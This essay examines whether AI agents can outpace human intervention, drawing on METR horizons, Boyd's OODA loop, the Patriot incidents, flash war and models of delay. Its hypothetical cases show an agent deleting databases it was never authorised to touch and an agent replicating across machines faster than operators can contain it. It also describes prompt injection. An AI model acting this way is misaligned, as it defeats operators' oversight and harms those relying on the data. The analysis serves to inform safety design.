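# Can AI agents act faster than people can respond? Tempo, decision cycles and human intervention

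## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools, so it can run commands, edit files, send messages and spend money without a person carrying out each step. Agents can work without a break, and many copies of one agent can work at once. An agent's operators are the people responsible for it, who set it running and have the authority to stop it. When an agent starts doing something its operators do not want, does it finish before they can stop it?

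In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to free up storage, and the agent starts deleting customer databases that nobody told it to touch. It deletes one per second, so all 200 are gone after three minutes and twenty seconds. A monitoring program sends an alert after one minute, but the engineer on call doesn't read it until minute four. The engineer spends ten minutes working out that the cause is the agent and not a failing disk, then phones a manager for permission to cut off the agent's access. The engineer cuts it off at minute twenty, more than 16 minutes after the last database was deleted.

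If the storage system in this example kept deleted databases in a recycle bin for thirty days, the company would lose an afternoon instead of its business, even though the agent and the engineer acted at the same speeds as before. The outcome therefore depends on whether the deletion can be undone as well as on who is quicker.

### Response time, latency, throughput, tempo

*Response time* is the time from an agent's first harmful action to containment. *Containment* is the point at which the agent can no longer extend the harm, whether or not anyone has repaired the damage. Response time has four parts: detection, investigation, decision and execution. In the invented case, detection took four minutes, investigation took ten, and decision and execution together took six. Cutting off access took very little of the twenty minutes.

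*Latency* is the delay between an event and an actor's next action in response to it. *Throughput* is the number of actions completed per unit of time. If a washing machine takes forty minutes per load, a laundrette with ten machines has ten times the throughput of a laundrette with one, but a customer with a single load still waits forty minutes.

Running more copies of an agent lets more work happen at once, but it doesn't make each step faster. Ten copies would delete the 200 databases in twenty seconds, because no deletion depends on another. They would help much less with a break-in, where the intruder must get into one machine before it can see the next. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide from 2014, compares one person running at ten times normal speed with ten ordinary people searching in parallel. The fast person would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while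 the ten people would find it only a bit sooner than one would. Likewise, ten more engineers defending a system can handle ten more alerts at once, but they can't cut a ten-minute investigation to one minute.

*Tempo* is the rate at which one side completes useful cycles of observing, deciding and acting, relative to its opponent. The idea comes from military thought, especially John Boyd's model of the decision cycle. An agent that issues a thousand commands and learns nothing from the results has high throughput but low tempo, because its cycles are not useful.

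### Loss of control

*Loss of control* here means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot readily stop or correct them. Other writers use the phrase for anything up to the end of human civilisation. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reviewed these uses in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and found that even people who discuss the subject at length often leave control undefined. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They also argue that control comes in levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at higher ones. The engineer in the invented case lost control of an agent for twenty minutes. Whether the company lost control of its business depended on what could be recovered from the recycle bin, and humanity's control was unaffected. The distinction matters because the best direct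 evidence, a set of incidents in July 2026, concerns particular agents and operators, while the people most worried about speed usually have a much larger loss in mind.

Chin and colleagues also describe control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention that runs until the goal is met. The loop can break if there is too little time to react, if indicators lag behind events, or if an intervention comes at the wrong moment. An operator can therefore lose control slowly, with plenty of time to act but no idea that anything is wrong.

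### Task horizon

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes in minutes and hours, and it is easy to mistake for a speed. A model's *task horizon* is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that it completes at a given success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, maintains the standard figures, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve amounts to

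P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the 50% horizon: when t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The formula does not include the time the agent took. Two agents can have the same two-hour horizon even if one finishes a two-hour task in ten minutes and the other takes three hours. METR does not report agents' times because they vary so much with the company that serves the model and the set-up around it. It does say that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go and looking fewer things up. The horizon also does not measure how long an agent can keep working alone. In a list of such misreadings published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors describes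 the horizon as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" excludes throughput, so METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems, which a crowd could share out, as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The figures are also rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and by November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported that capabilities had become harder to measure.

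Reanalyses support the same conclusion. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The doubling rate of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal proportional increases in human time are not equal increases in difficulty for an AI. A model gets from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. A horizon therefore roughly indicates how complicated a plan an agent can carry out, but not how quickly it will do so.

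### The argument from speed

The argument that speed defeats human intervention needs four premises.

1. Agents act much faster than the people who would have to stop them.
2. An agent can complete a serious harm, or make it irreversible, within the human response time.
3. Nobody can slow the agents or quicken the responders enough to close the gap.
4. The agent's own errors, and an opponent who adapts, do not cancel its advantage.

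If all four premises are true, operators cannot count on stopping a misbehaving agent once it has begun, and have to rely on safety measures they arranged beforehand. The sections below test each premise.

The speed of agents gets most of the attention, but on its own it proves the least. Pocket calculators have been faster than accountants for half a century, and this has not caused alarm. Much more depends on the kind of harm. Publishing a password takes a moment and can't be undone, while building a weapon takes parts, premises and weeks. The argument that agents can act faster than people can respond could well be sound for the password and unsound for the weapon, so it is probably a mistake to look for a single verdict on AI speed.

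Operators have some obvious ways to close the gap. They can put a person *in the loop*, who must approve each action, and give up much of the speed for which they wanted an agent. They can put a person *on the loop*, who watches and can intervene, and accept that person's response time. Or they can decide in advance how to respond to problems. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shoplifter who takes chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. Large organisations are slow to solve problems, but an employee can step in at once because the company worked out its procedures over months or years. In the storage case, a rule that stopped the agent after ten deletions would have saved 190 databases before the engineer had read the alert. It is harder to say whether such rules catch harms that nobody foresaw.

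The last premise concerns what happens when things go wrong for the agent. A 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent fails half the time, and a failed attempt can set off an alarm. An opponent may also have a high *adaptation rate*, meaning that it quickly changes its methods in response to what the other side does. If an engineer replaces the stolen password, the agent has to start again, however fast it had worked. METR's figures do not measure how agents cope with this, because the tasks behind them are self-contained and involve no interaction with people, hostile or not.

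### Bostrom's teacup and Critch's film

The idea predates today's AI agents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "speed superintelligence", a mind that does what a human mind does, but much faster. His simplest example is an emulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it could watch the cup fall for several hours and have time to order a replacement. (Bostrom's figure is high for a one-metre fall, which takes a little under half a second and would seem to last about an hour and a quarter at that speed.) He distinguishes this from "collective superintelligence", which consists of many smaller minds working together. The distinction is close to the one between latency and throughput. He also notes that the outside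 world would seem very slow to a fast mind, which might cope in part by being tiny or by living in a virtual world.

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch noticed that when he told a story of how AI might go wrong, listeners would think of a way to block that particular story and stop worrying. *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* (Critch, 2022) instead recommends showing people a clip from a high-speed camera in which people near a stopping train look almost frozen. The viewer then imagines AI systems all over the world deciding and acting ten million times faster than people, for a year of our time and ten million years of theirs. To such systems, people would look like plants or rocks. The analogy is useful because it doesn't depend on any one plan of attack. Critch offers it to start people thinking rather than as proof.

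The figure of ten million is weakly supported. Readers of the post traced it to dividing a processor's roughly one billion ticks a second by a neuron's roughly one hundred firings. But a model needs an enormous number of ticks for each step of its reasoning. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* did arrive at one to two million times the speed of the brain, assuming purpose-built chips and about 2,400 times the hardware that a copy of GPT-4 was then rumoured to use. In Critch's film, a crowd looks frozen at a far smaller ratio. One reader worked out from the frame rates that the film runs about 26 times slower than life. METR's "several times faster" covers whole tasks rather than single actions, and at that ratio a person would seem like a slow colleague.

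Other readers objected that thinking faster does not make physical action faster. The energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed, so a drone that flew a hundred times faster would need ten thousand times the energy. A plan that needs human help also moves at human speed. One reply asked them to picture two rival firms, one of which gets only four days a year to act. That firm is in trouble even if its rival's machinery is no better than its own. The reply seems right about deciding and planning, but it does not answer the objection about the drone's physical limits.

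### Other clocks

A broader version of the objection about hands is that the rest of the world sets the pace. *Superintelligence 6*, the next guide in the reading-group series, credits an early form of it to the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that faster thinking would not speed up progress much because slower processes would soon limit it. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, takes a related view of current AI. It treats AI as a transformative technology like electricity and the internet, not as a separate species.

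*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast society changes. Kapoor and his colleagues call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they point out that while AI may well speed up drug discovery, new drugs must still pass clinical trials, which take years. They accuse both the industry's enthusiasts and some of its fiercest critics of assuming that a superintelligence would remove such obstacles. They also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The recycle bin is a small example of resilience, because it made the harm reversible without changing how fast the agent acted or how fast the person could respond.

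This only partly answers the argument from speed, because Kapoor and colleagues are writing about how long a society takes to transform, which can be very different from how long one agent needs to do damage. A new drug needs the cooperation of patients, doctors and regulators, but an agent can delete data without anyone's cooperation. Slow institutions hold an agent back only when its plan depends on them, which may be true of most of the grandest plans but few of the small ones. Institutions can also slow the people who have to stop the agent. In the storage case, the engineer already knew what was wrong at minute fourteen, and the other six minutes were spent getting permission and acting on it.

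## John Boyd's decision loop and what war has shown about speed

People who expect AI to act faster than anyone can respond often borrow their vocabulary from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot. He flew at the very end of the Korean War and then taught air combat for six years. He had a standing bet of $40 that he could start with any challenger on his tail and beat him within forty seconds, and he never lost it. After retiring in 1975, he studied military history, working backwards from the German tank generals to Sun Tzu, and presented his findings in slide briefings to officers, politicians and journalists. He published almost nothing, but the slides appeared as a book after his death, *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018).

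### Four steps and a good many arrows

Boyd's model of a decision cycle, the OODA loop, has four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot sees the aircraft ahead of him bank (observe), takes this as the start of a left turn (orient), chooses to cut inside the turn (decide) and moves the stick (act). The result gives him something new to observe.

Boyd used the phrase "OODA loop" for some twenty years without drawing the loop. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he still described it in 1989 as four steps in a row. He didn't need a sketch until the early 1990s, for a short last briefing called "The Essence of Winning and Losing". The corrected diagram in the *Discourse* has four headings, and each step feeds the next. But decisions and actions also feed back into observation, so the actor keeps watching without waiting for a cycle to finish. Two more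 arrows, which Boyd labelled "implicit guidance and control", start from orientation. One goes straight to action, skipping the decision, and the other goes back to observation.

Orientation is the most detailed part of Boyd's diagram. It includes cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and the analysis and synthesis that combine them. Boyd gave it so much room because it also directly guides action and observation, as the extra arrows show. A pilot who has followed a hundred left turns moves the stick without deciding anything, which makes him very quick. But he also looks for the left turn he expects, and may see one that isn't there. Boyd also called decision "hypothesis" and action "test", so a pilot who is wrong about the turn should find out as soon as he acts.

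### An overshoot in six seconds

This example, with invented timings, shows what it means to get inside an opponent's loop. It uses a manoeuvre that "Patterns of Conflict", Boyd's longest briefing, calls a "buttonhook". A pursuer is close behind a defender and gaining on him. The pursuer needs three seconds from seeing a change to moving his own aircraft, but the defender does something new every two seconds, so he has changed again before the pursuer responds.

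The defender breaks hard to the left at second zero, then reverses to the right and slows down at second two. At second three the pursuer responds to the first break by banking left, toward a place where the defender no longer is. He now recognizes the reversal and turns hard right at second five, but by then he has slid past the defender, who straightened out a second earlier. At second six the defender is behind him with a clear shot.

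Each of the pursuer's moves was a sound response to the situation he had seen, but that situation had ended a second before he moved. Trying harder wouldn't have helped him much, because each correction created a new position that he also had to understand. In his slides, Boyd says the method works because the opponent cannot form a mental picture that matches what is happening, so he becomes confused and then over-reacts or under-reacts.

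The pursuer was flying faster than the defender and overshot him. Boyd wanted a fighter that could both lose and gain energy more quickly than its opponent. Even in the cockpit, the advantage he had in mind was the ability to quickly change what the aircraft was doing, which is different from flying fast.

### The popular reading and Boyd's own

Frans Osinga, a Dutch fighter pilot who became a professor of war studies, argues that Boyd used the loop to show how organisms and organisations adapt. His standard study of Boyd, which began as a doctoral thesis, Osinga (2005), *Science, Strategy and War*, was written partly to correct the popular version of the theory, in which two sides run the same four-step cycle and the faster one wins. TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015), a post by a computer-security blogger tired of vendors who sold speed as a cure for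 hacking, collects the study's main passages on the point. Osinga grants that Boyd often recommended going through the cycle faster. But someone who reacts very quickly without learning from his observations will keep being surprised.

An early slide of Boyd's "Patterns of Conflict" says that to win we should "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries", and then adds that it would be better still to get inside their loop. The popular reading leaves out the second part. Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, writes that Boyd never claimed a decisive advantage for the side with the faster loop, which seems too generous to Boyd given the first part.

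Boyd never defined the second half either. The closest Richards finds to a definition comes 132 slides into the briefing, where Boyd describes it as observing, orienting, deciding and acting "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity". Speed is one of three elements, alongside concealment and unpredictability. Boyd took the method from Sun Tzu, who paired *cheng*, the move an opponent expects, with *ch'i*, the one he doesn't. A commander uses the expected move to hold the opponent's attention, then suddenly strikes somewhere else. The strike has to be fast, but the commander can take as long as he needs to prepare it, and most of the work is in knowing what the opponent expects.

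Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes an artificial contest between two sides. Side B has the inherently faster decision loop, but side A can monitor how B is interpreting events, while B cannot do the same to A. This better orientation lets A control the pace and shape of the action, and B uses its extra speed to react. If A fails to press its advantage, B's speed may let it recover the initiative.

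In the hypothetical storage case, orientation took ten of the twenty minutes before containment, although the agent hadn't tried to confuse anyone. An agent that switched to a new method whenever someone blocked the old one would be much more like Boyd's fighter pilot, because the engineer's diagnosis could be out of date by the time it was finished.

### Is the theory true?

Boyd's followers have a fair point that size and technology don't fully explain victory. Richards cites the military scholar Stephen Biddle, who found that since 1900 the larger force has won only about 60% of the time, and the more technologically advanced force about half the time. Tempo could be another factor, but calculating a similar percentage for it requires a way to tell which side had the higher tempo before knowing which side won. Richards makes this harder when he says that whoever produces confusion, paralysis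 and collapse in the enemy is operating inside the enemy's loop, however one draws it. That definition makes the theory hard to disprove, because most defeated armies are confused by the end.

Boyd's evidence was a set of historical cases he chose himself. The first three were the German defeat of France in 1940, the American F-86 fighter against the Soviet-built MiG-15 in Korea, and an Israeli raid in 1976. His use of German history has drawn the most criticism. In *The Blind Strategist* (2021), Stephen Robinson argues that Boyd relied on self-serving accounts by German generals and on the British theorist B. H. Liddell Hart, and so admired a style of war that the Germans had not really practised. According to Robinson, the Germans were much more interested in encircling and destroying armies than in bewildering them. He adds that Boyd kept his theory even after franker German commanders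 contradicted it, which conflicts with Boyd's own emphasis on learning from new information.

Rob Ehlers, a retired Air Force intelligence officer with a doctorate in military history, reviewed the book for The Strategy Bridge in *#Reviewing The Blind Strategist*. He accepts Robinson's criticism of Boyd's sources and most of his criticism of Boyd's stubbornness. But he thinks Robinson is wrong to discard the rest of Boyd's work, because German campaigns from Poland to Greece did use speed and surprise to put the enemy at a disadvantage, regardless of what the generals later wrote about them. Brown, who has written his own history of Boyd's influence on the Marines, accuses Robinson of being just as selective with the scholarship on Boyd. Ehlers seems right that the ideas can survive the loss of some examples, but the loss still weakens the case for a theory that already rested on hand-picked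 victories.

Another criticism is that large organisations don't have loops at all. The British officer Jim Storr, whom Osinga and Richards both quote, calculated the length of a loop for an army division. An operation takes about 24 hours to carry out and at least 12 to plan, so one loop should take 36 hours. Yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster than that. Storr concluded that observing, orienting and acting go on continuously and that commanders make decisions only now and then. Richards replies that this refutes the four-step circle but not Boyd's later sketch. The reply works, but if everything happens at once, "the speed of the loop" no longer refers to anything a person could time.

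Robinson accepts the loop as a sound model of tactics but denies that it is useful above that level. Ehlers disagrees and cites the strategist Colin Gray, who considered it a grand theory. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* mostly agrees with Robinson, because strategy depends less on quick decisions than on finding the right problem, whereas both pilots in a dogfight already know the one problem they face.

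### When waiting won

Speed alone does not decide wars, and haste can lead to defeat. Alastair Luft, a Canadian officer, gives examples in The Strategy Bridge's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2020). Germany's Schlieffen Plan to defeat France in 1914 depended on speed, but speed could not make up for the plan's rigidity. In 1950 General Douglas MacArthur advanced into North Korea so quickly that he drew China into the war, and his forces suffered heavy defeats that November and December.

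Luft's own proposal comes from boxing. A boxer who throws a jab and then a cross is most exposed in the instant between them, which Luft calls the half-beat. A punch timed for that instant lands, while a faster punch thrown at another moment may not. Slowing down on purpose can even help, since an opponent who has settled into a slow rhythm is badly placed when it suddenly changes. Someone who decides as fast as possible may lose track of what the other side is doing and so be unable to tell when to strike.

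Richards notes that insurgents deliberately slow a war down because time wears out a foreign army sooner than it wears them out. He also cites a 1995 paper on car design in which the manufacturer finished sooner by delaying decisions, because engineers who waited until they knew enough did not have to redo the work.

In each of these cases, the side that waited learned something or saw its opponent weaken, and it lost nothing essential in the meantime. Operators who wait while an agent copies a secret file can't count on either the benefit or the limited loss. Boyd would probably have accepted most of this. Grant Hammond, who edited the *Discourse*, explains that Boyd's idea of "rapidity" included judging when to slow down.

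### Decision advantage

Military writers on AI have mostly adopted the popular reading of Boyd's loop and seek "decision advantage", the ability to reach good decisions sooner than the enemy. In *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?*, Raska (2025) makes the optimistic case. An AI system can sift drone footage in seconds, while people might need hours, and he reports that Ukrainian forces have used such systems to strike before Russian units could respond. Within two decades, he expects loops that run largely without people for jobs such as intercepting hypersonic missiles. He also expects enemies to feed those systems decoys and false data.

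An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief (2026) takes the competitive argument further. It argues that AI can shrink observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the cycle runs at human speed as long as a person decides, so a rival who removes the person will run orders of magnitude faster. Its example is computer security, where an industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock follows the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. Attackers can therefore exploit a flaw while its repair waits for human review.

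The article points out that reviewers who redo the machine's work lose the speed they wanted from it, while those who don't may only be signing off. Reporters at +972 Magazine and Local Call found something like this in the Israeli military's use of Lavender, a system that generated lists of targets in Gaza. Operators approved targets too quickly to check them meaningfully. This kind of review adds delay but hardly any safety. The article recommends that militaries either slow a system down until a person can properly check it, or admit that it is autonomous and design the controls to match.

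Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that the loop is the right frame. People who talk of outpacing the enemy's loop assume that the enemy thinks as they do and has similar information about the same situation. A fast decision can also be a bad one, or come at the wrong moment. And a loop that describes one pilot fighting another is hard to apply when hundreds of people and machines work at different speeds and depend on each other's results. He thinks AI will help soonest in duller work such as maintenance, where good data exist and nobody is trying to corrupt them.

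The evidence from Ukraine supports the claim that AI speeds up observation, which may be all that matters to a gun crew with a target in the open. It is weaker evidence on whether AI helps a headquarters understand the war better. In Boyd's theory, most of the advantage comes from orientation, which none of these writers measures.

### An enemy inside the loop

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) describes a peculiar weakness in an AI agent's orientation. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. If a company's agent reads a web page to summarise it, and the page contains a line telling the agent to send its passwords to a certain address, the agent may do so. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

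Boyd's pilots got inside an opponent's loop by acting sooner. The attacker who wrote that web page gets inside more literally, by supplying what the agent observes. Raghavan and Schneier describe attacks on every stage of the loop. An attacker can plant text in front of the agent (observe), poison its training data months earlier (orient), corrupt how it chooses (decide), or tamper with its tools (act). They conclude that a loop's speed is irrelevant when the adversary controls its sensors and actuators. Speed may even make things worse, because a faster loop leaves less time for verification, and an agent that decides in milliseconds can begin acting for the attacker just as quickly. They argue that a designer can make an agent any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three.

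"Irrelevant" is a little strong, because an attacker seldom controls everything an agent sees, and a fast agent may have time to compare several sources before a slow one has read the first. A reader of the essay also objected to its claim that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations, since shops and hospitals run on people, who are unreliable. But the argument holds for the common case in which the agent trusts a source that someone else wrote, and more speed doesn't make that source more reliable.

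The argument also implies an advantage for operators trying to stop a misbehaving agent, because they normally control its sensors and actuators. They grant its passwords, network access and tools, and an agent without access to the customer databases cannot delete them, however fast it acts. No fighter pilot ever had this control over his opponent. The advantage lasts only as long as operators keep that control, and they have to set most of the limits before anything goes wrong.

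### Predict-act

In *Untying the OODA Loop* (November 2026), Sam White of the US Army War College argues that the loop is disappearing in three stages. First, sensors and software merge observing and orienting into a single act of recognition, as in the F-35 fighter, whose computers combine several feeds into one picture on the pilot's visor. Systems then begin to anticipate what an enemy will do next. Finally, the decision becomes part of the prediction, leaving only "predict-act", in which the machine calculates one outcome, gives it a confidence score, and acts if the score crosses a threshold that a person set earlier.

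Some weapons already work like this. White's examples include Aegis and Phalanx, which defend warships by predicting where an incoming missile will be and firing at that point. He thinks the military is extending this approach without noticing how far it has gone. Unlike a loop, an arrow doesn't correct itself through feedback, and a system that predicts what will happen without understanding why can be fooled by an enemy who does something absent from its training data. White wants commanders to set confidence thresholds very carefully, requiring near certainty in an unclear crisis and less when a ship is under fire, and to make restraint the default when there is doubt.

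One reader replied that White had started from the four-step circle rather than Boyd's sketch. The reader argued that a fused picture improves only observation and leaves out orientation, in which people notice that something expected is missing and change their idea of what is going on. The reader also said that the confidence score reflects choices about data and labels made long before the battle. This second point is a serious problem for White's remedy, because a threshold on the score catches only low-confidence outputs and lets confident mistakes through.

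### The Patriot in 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq provides the best record of what happens when operators supervise a weapon that acts faster than they can. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, can track, classify and engage targets automatically, because a ballistic missile leaves operators very little time to think. During the invasion, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed all of them. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of the targets they engaged were friendly.

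The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have corrected the mistake. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard. The British board of inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

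A day later an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar, which turned out to belong to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. The pilot acted hastily and misjudged the situation, and automation contributed only a warning light.

On 2 April a Patriot unit detected what looked like a ballistic missile, though no missile existed. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado incident, crews were keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for a possible shot, thinking that the decision to fire was still to come. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired without a further decision once the launchers were ready. The interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 and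 killed its pilot.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot system's performance. It noted that with some 41,000 coalition sorties and about 60 Patriot units, a unit's radar had a friendly aircraft in view millions of times, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen. The board thought the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which Iraq never mounted. A second's hesitation would be fatal in such an attack, but in the war the crews were fighting it would have saved three lives.

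### A wargame, and the flash war

A Patriot battery that fires by mistake can kill its own side's pilots. Two rival automated forces could in theory do worse by responding to each other. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explored this in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) with a wargame that set the United States and its allies against China in a future confrontation in East Asia. AI and autonomous systems were common in the scenario, and players acting for governments could choose how much freedom to give their machines.

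The players gave their forces more autonomy to signal resolve. In one episode, systems in autonomous mode responded to an unforeseen situation with force that the people in charge did not want. According to Daniels's summary of the findings, machine speed made escalation quicker and weakened deterrence, and the machines handled signals of de-escalation less well than people might have. The game also suggested that crewed forces deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because an attacker risks less by sinking an uncrewed vessel than by killing a crew.

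This was a single exploratory game, and people wrote the rules for its machines' behavior, so it cannot be used to estimate how probable such an escalation is. But players gave up control on purpose because doing so made their threats more credible, and a real government might find that attractive too.

Scharre calls the extreme case a "flash war", after the stock-market crash of May 2010, in which automated traders helped send prices plunging within minutes. He argues that rival militaries keep their software secret, so neither can test how its own systems will behave when they meet the other's. Each side's machines respond to the other's faster than people can follow, and together they may do something that neither side intended. A regulator can halt trading in a market and an exchange can cancel trades afterwards, but nobody has the power to halt two armies or cancel a missile strike.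 White imagines the same sequence between nuclear powers, set off by a faulty sensor and finished before any leader knows that a crisis has begun.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, agreed in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that the fear of losing a war fought at machine speed could make a crisis less stable, but he stressed that commanders have strong reasons to avoid weapons they can't control. Historians have also questioned whether wars start by accident. Marc Trachtenberg has argued that even before the First World War, the usual example, governments saw the danger and chose to go on.

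Phalanx also differs from the weapons a flash war would require. It shoots at missiles already on their way to the ship, so if two ships that carry it meet, neither system would have anything to shoot at. In a flash war, both sides must let machines begin attacks, or at least respond to them by firing on the other side's forces. Ships and tanks also take hours or days to move into position. The argument is therefore strongest for missiles already in range and for computer networks, where Scharre himself takes the danger seriously, and weak for a war that needs an army to move. Short exchanges of fire that leaders then have to explain or avenge seem much more plausible than an entire war in seconds.

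After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). The same month, governments in Geneva gave experts two years to draft international rules for autonomous weapons and left open whether the rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

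### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Tensions were already high because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard on 1 September. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the bunker south of Moscow that received the warning, was supposed to pass it to his superiors. He reported a malfunction instead, before he could confirm that it was one.

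He later explained that five missiles made no sense because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds. He also said that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar, which would detect any missiles once they came over the horizon, showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

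This was orientation in Boyd's sense, because Petrov had the same observation as the computer but a better idea of what it could mean. The case also suggests a weakness in confidence thresholds. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that the system had rated the reliability of its warning as "highest", so even requiring near-certainty, as White would in a crisis, might not have stopped an automatic response.

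Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would have wanted confirmation from other sources before they launched anything. The popular account that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is therefore probably too simple. Petrov also decided quickly, within minutes, and by his own account was only about half sure he was right. But he had a little time to spare, because a missile from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive and the radars would settle the question before then. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had one minute, and a few more seconds might have prevented the mistake. The agent in the storage case had finished before the engineer read the alert. An engineer who caught such an agent partway through would do better to cut it off first and work out afterwards whether it was to blame.

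## When a faster actor outruns a slower one: the arithmetic of delay

If people spend an hour working out what an agent is doing, the delay can allow anywhere from almost none to almost all of the possible harm, depending on how the harm grows during that hour. A few simple models show how much the pattern of growth matters.

### Harm that doubles

Suppose an agent copies itself to other machines and every copy does the same, so the number of machines it controls doubles every d minutes. Operators contain it after a response time of T minutes, and they stop every copy at once. If the agent started on one machine, the number it controls at containment is

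N = 2^(T/d)

With a doubling time of 60 minutes and a response time of ten hours, the agent gets ten doublings and controls 1,024 machines. If it doubles every 30 minutes instead, it gets twenty doublings and controls 1,048,576 machines, about a thousand times as many. But if the operators also halve their response time, to five hours, the agent is back to ten doublings and 1,024 machines.

The number of doublings depends only on the ratio T/d, so an agent doesn't have to be fast. One that doubles every three days and runs for sixty days before anyone contains it also doubles twenty times and reaches the same million machines.

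The last doubling adds about as many machines as all the earlier ones together. If the agent's copies double every hour, a team that finishes an hour sooner halves the damage, whether it saves that hour on detection or on getting a manager's permission. Incomplete containment gains little time, because an agent that loses 90% of its copies needs only 3.3 doublings, or about three hours and twenty minutes, to replace them.

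### Harm that adds up, and harm that happens once

Most of the harm an agent can do doesn't spread by itself. The agent in the storage case deleted one database per second, regardless of how many it had already deleted. For harm like this, the damage equals the rate multiplied by the response time, until nothing is left to damage. Before that limit, halving the response time halves the damage, whereas with harm that doubles, it would have cut the number of machines affected from a million to a thousand.

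The total that can be lost matters as much as the rate of loss. There were only 200 databases to delete, and all of them were gone before the engineer's twenty minutes were up, so a four-day response would have lost no more. To save half of them, the company needed to stop the deletions within 100 seconds.

When the harm is a single irreversible act, such as publishing a password, it does not accumulate over time, and operators can prevent it only by containing the agent before it acts. If the agent needs two hours to find the password, they have two hours to stop it, but they can use that time only if something about the search looks wrong to them. If the agent already has the password, they may have a second. Cutting the response time from ten hours to five would make no difference in either case.

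### Correcting with old information

These models assume that operators respond once and that the response is final. Often they would rather keep a system running and steer it back to normal. Suppose agents buy goods for a warehouse, and a fault makes them mistake a high stock level for high demand. A surplus makes them buy more and a shortfall makes them buy less, so any gap between the actual stock and the target grows in proportion to its size. The staff correct the gap in proportion to its size too, but their figures are some hours old. If x is the gap, a its growth rate, k the strength of the correction and τ the delay, then

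dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

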